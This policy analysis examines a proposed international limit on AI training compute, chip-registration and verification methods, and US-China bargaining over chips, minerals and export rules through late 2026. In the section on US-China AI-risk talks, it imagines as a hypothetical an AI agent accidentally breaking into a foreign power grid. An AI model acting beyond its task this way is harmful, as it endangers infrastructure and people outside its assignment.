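| O'Keefe | No figure; depends on dangerous abilities | No figure; governments monitor the largest cloud users |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval needed above 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents |
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | Export controls on weights of models above 10^26 operations | 50,000 H100-equivalents for a middle-group country over three years |
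| November 2026 US rule | None | Licence above 12 million TPP, or 757 H100s, for customers from embargoed countries |

In the draft, the limit on unregistered chips supports the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which is about 2.5 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could train a small model but would need years to train a forbidden one.

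Developers have already built models using more training than a ban at 10^24 operations would allow. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that amount, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Owners could keep using these models but add no more than 10^23 operations of further training.

The registration limit would also reach beyond the big AI companies. Eight of Nvidia's B200s are enough to exceed it, so a university with a single eight-chip server would have to register. Before the university could train a model with more than 10^22 operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The draft requires members to register all such clusters within 120 days, but according to a table in its appendix, the smallest ones are not expected to be registered until the second year.

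Members would need to tighten the current American limit on remote access before using it in such an agreement. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 757 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in 15 days. A foreign data centre can rent that much computing power to a Chinese company without a licence, which is enough for two training runs a month that the draft would forbid.

### Checking how members use their chips

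Factory counts and location checks can show that a member's chips are in a registered building, which is enough for a supplier ban, but not what the chips are being used for. An agreement that limits training also needs checks that can distinguish a cluster training a new model from one answering questions with an old model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a demanding standard for these checks, which is to make a violation at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a forbidden run take a hundred times as long.

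Data centres could keep a log of what each chip did and when. Inspectors would pick some entries, repeat the same work on other chips and compare the results. If the log accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a large secret run. The method requires the owner to hand over code and perhaps model weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve.

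Another method needs no access to code. Chips used to train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups.

Suppose the slow connection carries 10 megabytes a second. A group producing 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, needs only 0.4 megabytes a second. But several groups training a 100-billion-parameter model together might have to exchange 200 gigabytes after every update, which would take more than five hours. Ten thousand updates would take over six years. Developers could shorten this by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, so inspectors would have to revise the limit as training methods improved. The limit would also interfere with legitimate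 services that send images or video.

Slow connections would not be enough to enforce the draft's ban, because a group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations by itself in about three months. Groups small enough to prevent this would struggle to run the largest models. The method suits an agreement that bans only the largest training runs, such as those above 10^26 operations, which would take one group 25 years.

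Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips draw. If this were the only check, an operator could easily fool it by training more slowly so that the work looked like ordinary use. Measuring power works better if inspectors first review the code during an approved task, record the power pattern and later check that it has not changed. As a last resort, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off.

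These methods are designed to detect training. It is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing forbidden work, such as research towards a more powerful successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this problem was manageable because models at the time did not obviously seem able to speed up such research much. As models get better at AI research, that judgement becomes weaker, and so does the case for limiting only training.

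Military sites are another problem, so the draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive facilities. The Pentagon and the Chinese military would probably reject inspections without this exception. However, smaller countries might ask why their own laboratories are inspected more strictly.

### From an export licence to shared control of the chip

Inspectors would have less to do if the chip could prove how its owner had used it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. The second processor would monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. It could sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^24 operations to train" without revealing the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its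 secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

The device could start as a condition of export and later serve a treaty. Petrie and colleagues expected its development to be driven by American export controls and by companies' wish to protect their models from theft. At first an exporter might use it only to confirm that a chip was in Malaysia. Because the device's rules are software, the same chip could later enforce a limit on training. The power to change those rules could also pass from one government to a group of states that had to agree on any change. Chips sold during the supplier ban would then work under the broader agreement without being replaced.

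The export-control half of this path has weakened since the proposal appeared. Petrie and colleagues pointed to security requirements in the now-repealed AI Diffusion Rule. The Chip Security Act could replace that rule, but the Act's location checks require much less of a chip.

The chip security technology is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a version fitted beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so their draft agreement relies on on-site inspectors.

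Foreign governments would also have to believe that the device had no hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting every party monitor how factories make the parts. That would be hard to arrange after the devices had been made. If American companies developed the device in secret to meet a US licence condition, China would have good reason to reject it later, whatever the treaty promised. The founders would do better to publish the design before the first export.

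### Breaches and withdrawal

A violation could be over before members finish discussing it. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours. Under the draft, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, which is enough time to do this four times. The first warning therefore has to come from continuous monitoring at the site. The draft also lets members skip the usual steps in an emergency.

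The draft's procedure for surprise inspections has a serious flaw. The inspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. This would let the United States and China, whose secret projects would matter most, each veto inspections of their own sites. It would be better to let an inspection go ahead unless most members objected, though it is unclear whether either country would sign an agreement with that rule.

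If a breach is proven, the Council can demand extra monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. O'Keefe's main penalty is expulsion. In a supplier ban, the natural response is to suspend deliveries, which hurts a country that is still building its data centres but doesn't affect the chips it already has. A chip fitted with the device that Petrie and colleagues describe could stop working unless it received an update about every three months. Suspending updates too would then disable those chips within months, which makes suspension a better deterrent but also a greater threat to any country that depends on imported chips.

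Withdrawal is the harder case, because the departing country has broken no rule. The draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the country must hand over its registered chips and advanced chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. A country that had imported a few thousand chips might comply, but the United States would not dismantle its AI industry in order to leave, and the other members could hardly force it to.

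Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, in which the United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Suppliers have a simpler option with buyers. They can make returning the chips a condition of the original export licence, when the buyer still wants something from them.

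### Whether suppliers should go first

The case for starting with suppliers is mainly practical. Five governments can block exports of every important item in the chip supply chain, and they already have licensing systems for doing so. A worldwide cap on training would need new institutions, new powers over private data centres and a ban on some research.

Records from a supplier ban could become the first chip inventory for a later agreement, and inspectors would already know the factories. An early count would help because, as Scher and colleagues stress, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world total. Most countries other than China would have a strong reason to join, because only members could buy the best chips freely.

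Excluded countries may see a supplier ban as a cartel, in which a few rich states keep a valuable technology for themselves in the name of safety. An agreement led by the United States and China would face the same charge. Under the draft, other members can suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council decides on them. O'Keefe's plan answers the charge better because it gives poorer countries a part in writing the terms and something of value in return. A supplier ban could adopt both features with little loss of security.

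Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to make shared export controls survive a member's later decision to break them. Suppliers cannot recall chips they have already sold, and a supplier that changes its mind can resume sales at once. But suppliers depend on one another. If South Korea began selling HBM to China against the rules, the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines from Samsung and SK Hynix, and the United States could withhold other tools. Their concern is most serious for the United States, which has the most power to punish others and which nobody else could easily punish.

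The most serious risk is that the suppliers never widen the ban into a broader agreement. A working ban would protect their technological lead, while Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the costs of the agreement they propose. The officials and companies that benefited from the ban would argue for keeping it unchanged.

The founders could reduce this risk by making commitments at the start. They could publish the terms on which China or any other producer may join, including the limits the founders would accept on their own training once it joined. They could also let the ban expire after, say, five years unless every founder voted to renew it. An expiry date would tempt China to wait, but China would have less to gain from waiting if the founders could renew the ban whenever China had refused a reasonable offer.

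## Whether China would join: the record of chip bargaining

A supplier ban can grow into a broader agreement only if China eventually joins. One argument for export controls is that the United States can offer to lift them if China accepts limits and inspections. This works only if China wants the withheld goods enough to accept those terms, and believes that it will get the goods if it does and won't get them otherwise. Since 2024 the two governments have bargained over chips, minerals and export rules often enough to test these conditions.

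### Chips for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration has twice relaxed its controls on AI chips for China, and both times it asked for money. It began to license the H20 in August 2025, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from AI chips in China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that, in exchange for a 25% share, American companies could also sell China the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

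The Bureau of Industry and Security turned this announcement into a rule in January 2026. For chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Mondaq (2026), an exporter must show that the combined TPP it sends to China and Macau is less than half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It must also submit the buyer's procedures for preventing forbidden users from accessing the chips, and name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

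The chips must go to an American laboratory for testing, so they pass through American customs, where the government collects its share as a 25% import tariff. The tariff doesn't mention China, but one of its two product ranges, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4.5 to 5 terabytes per second, closely fits the H200.

These conditions bind exporters and their customers but require nothing of the Chinese government. Trump said he had discussed the sales with Xi Jinping, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing. But the published terms include no limits on Chinese AI, even if the sales were meant to obtain them.

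The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, attacked the decision for this reason. Its *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the decision a concession that would set a bad precedent for later negotiations. The criticism is fair, because the United States could no longer offer H200s in return for inspections without first taking them away. The revenue share would also cause trouble within a supplier ban, because South Korea would be giving up memory sales for security while the American government earned money from each licensed chip.

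### How many chips China let in

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Chinese government then restricted the imports because it wanted its technology companies to use domestic processors. In September 2026, Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported that the licensed chips still weren't being shipped.

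Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At $30,000 each, roughly what Chinese universities paid for smuggled ones, that would be about 80,000 chips. This estimate is consistent with a Financial Express report, citing Reuters, that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

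Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Their combined TPP was about two-thirds of the central estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. The Chinese government was keeping them out even though Huawei couldn't fill its orders.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The stock in Hong Kong suggests that import permission limited sales more than a lack of orders did, though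 Nvidia may have sent some of those chips hoping to find buyers.

Chinese companies and the Chinese government therefore seem to want different things. A company short of computing power would probably take the H200s. The government, which would have to sign any treaty, is willing to prolong the shortage to protect Huawei's market. This weakens the case for using finished chips as a bargaining tool, at least chips two generations behind Nvidia's best. The episode doesn't show how the government would respond to an offer of newer chips, because Washington never granted Nvidia's request to sell its Blackwell generation in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

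### Minerals for export rules

The clearest bargain of these two years involved minerals rather than chips. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all three. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, China also added controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, but during a dispute over Trump's tariffs rather than chips.

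In late September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes add up, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another. In October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

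China gave up a control it had widened only weeks earlier in exchange for the suspension of an American export control, which mostly returned both countries to where they had been in early September. Supporters of the leverage argument can point to China's concession, while the Straits Times concludes that China's mineral controls helped force Washington to back down. Both accounts fit the facts, because each government could hurt the other enough to get a new measure suspended. Neither obtained any limit on the other's AI.

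The two governments have since kept the truce in place through short extensions. In September 2026 they extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and in November each extended its own suspension to match. On 24 November China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

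Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund was more guarded. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), she stressed that China had extended a suspension, not abolished its controls. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and China still forbids sales to American military users. The Bureau has not repealed the Affiliates Rule either, and can bring it back without further notice.

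Founders of a supplier ban should expect China to use minerals against them too. China's 2024 ban on mineral exports targeted only the United States, but it could cut off a smaller member, such as the Netherlands, and offer to resume supplies if that member left the coalition. Members could reduce this risk by jointly stockpiling gallium and rare earths and promising to share them.

### The November rule and China's response

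The rule on remote access came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times account suggests that the timing had more to do with internal politics than with a planned bargaining move. Bessent had pushed for such a rule for months, but Trump's wish for good relations with Xi and other advisers' doubts had delayed it.

A scandal at Nvidia helped to end the delay. Jensen Huang, the most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as chief executive in mid-November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. She had worked at a Singaporean company accused of diverting chips. Beijing denied trying to spy on him, according to The Business Times. The scandal made a lenient policy harder to defend, and Bessent got his rule within days. Huang returned to his post on 23 November with Trump's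 help, so the opponents of controls may soon regain influence.

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, it expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also claimed that the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. Outsiders can't easily judge that claim, because each government publishes its own summary of what the leaders agreed.

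By early December China had not announced any measure that it tied to the chip rule. It gave Trump a warm welcome in Shenzhen and, five days after the meeting, extended the mineral suspension. On 30 November it announced that exports of certain legged robots would require a licence from 29 December, citing national security. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats this as a response to America's July restrictions on foreign robots.

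Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, offered an explanation for this restraint in a syndicated article on the website of NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. She said Chinese officials see Trump as their best option and want to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", so they have reason not to wreck the truce. On this view, the prospect of further controls influences China. But China may only be waiting. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to obtain licences, so most of the harm from the rule is still to come.

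The truce could also collapse over tariffs. A day after China extended the mineral suspension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods in response to excess manufacturing capacity. China's commerce ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to respond.

### Separate talks on AI risk

The two governments also began to discuss the dangers of AI while they argued over chips. Talks in Beijing in May 2026 produced no signed agreement. In September, after a summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said they had also agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI.

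If an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was not an attack. But the channel's value depends on details that still need settling. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

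In Shenzhen the leaders added a principle on military AI. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

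BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, claiming that the leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese summary in the article on NDTV's website includes any mention of such an agreement. The claim may be a loose description of the military principle and is best treated as unconfirmed.

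CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would raise them anyway, because they are the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. Keeping chips out of the formal talks has probably helped the talks survive, but it also means that the two governments have not tried the exchange the supplier-first plan depends on, in which China would accept limits on AI in return for the suppliers relaxing their controls.

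Trump and Xi have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site, relays a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the two will discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan. Trade will probably take up most of their time, because the truce is due to expire less than four weeks later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

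### Leverage, a weak card or a grievance

The Busan truce is the best evidence that controls create leverage, and China's restraint since November is weaker evidence of the same. In both cases, though, China was trying to prevent or undo a new restriction. It has not yet changed its AI policy in exchange for relief from an existing one.

Chatham House thinks chips make a poor bargaining tool because Chinese laboratories can adapt and American policy changes so often that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan struggle to plan. It would rather combine limits on computing power for training, restrictions on who may use powerful models, and checks on cloud customers. It wants allies to run these controls jointly, since evasion usually happens through gaps between national rules.

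The H200 episode supports Chatham House's view of finished chips. It is less informative about lithography machines and memory, which China can't yet replace and which would help Huawei rather than compete with it. An offer of spare parts for immersion lithography machines might interest Beijing much more than 600,000 H200s did. It would also be a bigger concession by the suppliers, because a working factory would strengthen China long after a batch of chips became obsolete.

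Many in China see the controls mainly as a grievance, and Beijing regards them as an attempt to contain its rise. In the syndicated article on NDTV's website, Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete and warned against "excessive illusions" about summit diplomacy. But China did not cancel the AI talks after the November rule, which suggests that the grievance does not rule out all cooperation. Xi said that the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately.

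But the agreements that survived, a hotline and an unmonitored principle, don't require China to open a factory or give up a chip. Inspections would require both, and a government that believes the inspectors' real purpose is to hold it back has little reason to admit them. The grievance may therefore be a serious obstacle to a treaty on hardware, even if it matters little for talks about risk.

### What China would gain by accepting inspections

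A limit on American training, which a supplier ban alone doesn't offer, might be worth more to China than access to American chips. China says it doesn't seek an all-powerful superintelligence and wants specialised AI that makes its industries more productive. It describes America's lightly regulated companies as the real danger. If China means this, it would give up little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, and the cap would restrain its rival. Otherwise, China would at least have to explain why it refused the offer.

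Mutual inspections would also show China where American computing power is and how its owners use it. China now has to guess, as the United States does about Huawei. China could also ask for reliable supplies of memory and machine parts in return for admitting inspectors, although the published draft treaty would freeze its chip industry in second place.

The drawbacks for China are easier to see. A count of its chips would expose smuggled hardware and the people who supplied it. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard doubts that China would enter a discussion that drew attention to its spying or endangered its supply networks. Inspections could also reveal military sites. China does not object to all foreign inspection, since it admits international inspectors to some civilian nuclear facilities. But as a recognised nuclear power it offers those facilities voluntarily, whereas an AI agreement would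 have to cover sites it would prefer to exclude.

Delay favours China on the supply side because its memory shortage may ease around 2028. The suppliers would then have less to offer, and China would lose less by leaving. The coalition should make its offer before then and spread the benefits over many years, for instance through spare parts and servicing, so that China has a continuing reason to stay.

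### Whether China could believe an American promise

The table follows the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip that a Chinese company could legally buy after each change in American policy.

| American decision | Fastest chip afterwards | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | H800, from March 2023 | 15,832 |
| October 2023 rule | H20 | 2,368 |
| April 2025 order | H20, only with a licence | 2,368 |
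| August 2025 licences | H20, for 15% of revenue | 2,368 |
| January 2026 rule | H200, with a 25% tariff | 15,832 |

In January 2026 the United States allowed China to buy chips with the same arithmetic speed as chips it had banned 27 months earlier, and with faster memory and faster links between chips. China had accepted no inspections and no limits on its AI in the meantime. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the United States will loosen its controls if China waits, which weakens any threat to maintain them until China signs.

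The same negotiator has reason to doubt a promise to lift them. The United States issued the remote-access rule even though China had kept its rare-earth controls suspended under the truce. The rule may not have broken the truce, but it showed that cooperating on one control doesn't protect China from new ones.

Trump also can't speak for Congress, where the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act are moving forward in the annual defence bill. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January. Building a chip factory takes longer than the two years Trump has left in office.

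American officials can make a similar complaint about China, which renews its mineral exports two months at a time. Neither government has much reason to rely on the other's word, but they could still exchange concessions in small steps, and either could stop if the other did. For example, China might declare the chips in one group of data centres and admit inspectors in return for a year's supply of parts for older machines.

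The other suppliers could make a larger American promise more credible. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea promised to supply China for as long as it passed inspections, a change of policy in Washington would not automatically end the deal. But the United States can block most of those exports alone under the foreign direct product rule, and it would have to give up that power for goods released under the agreement, preferably through a law, which the next president could not reverse by executive order.
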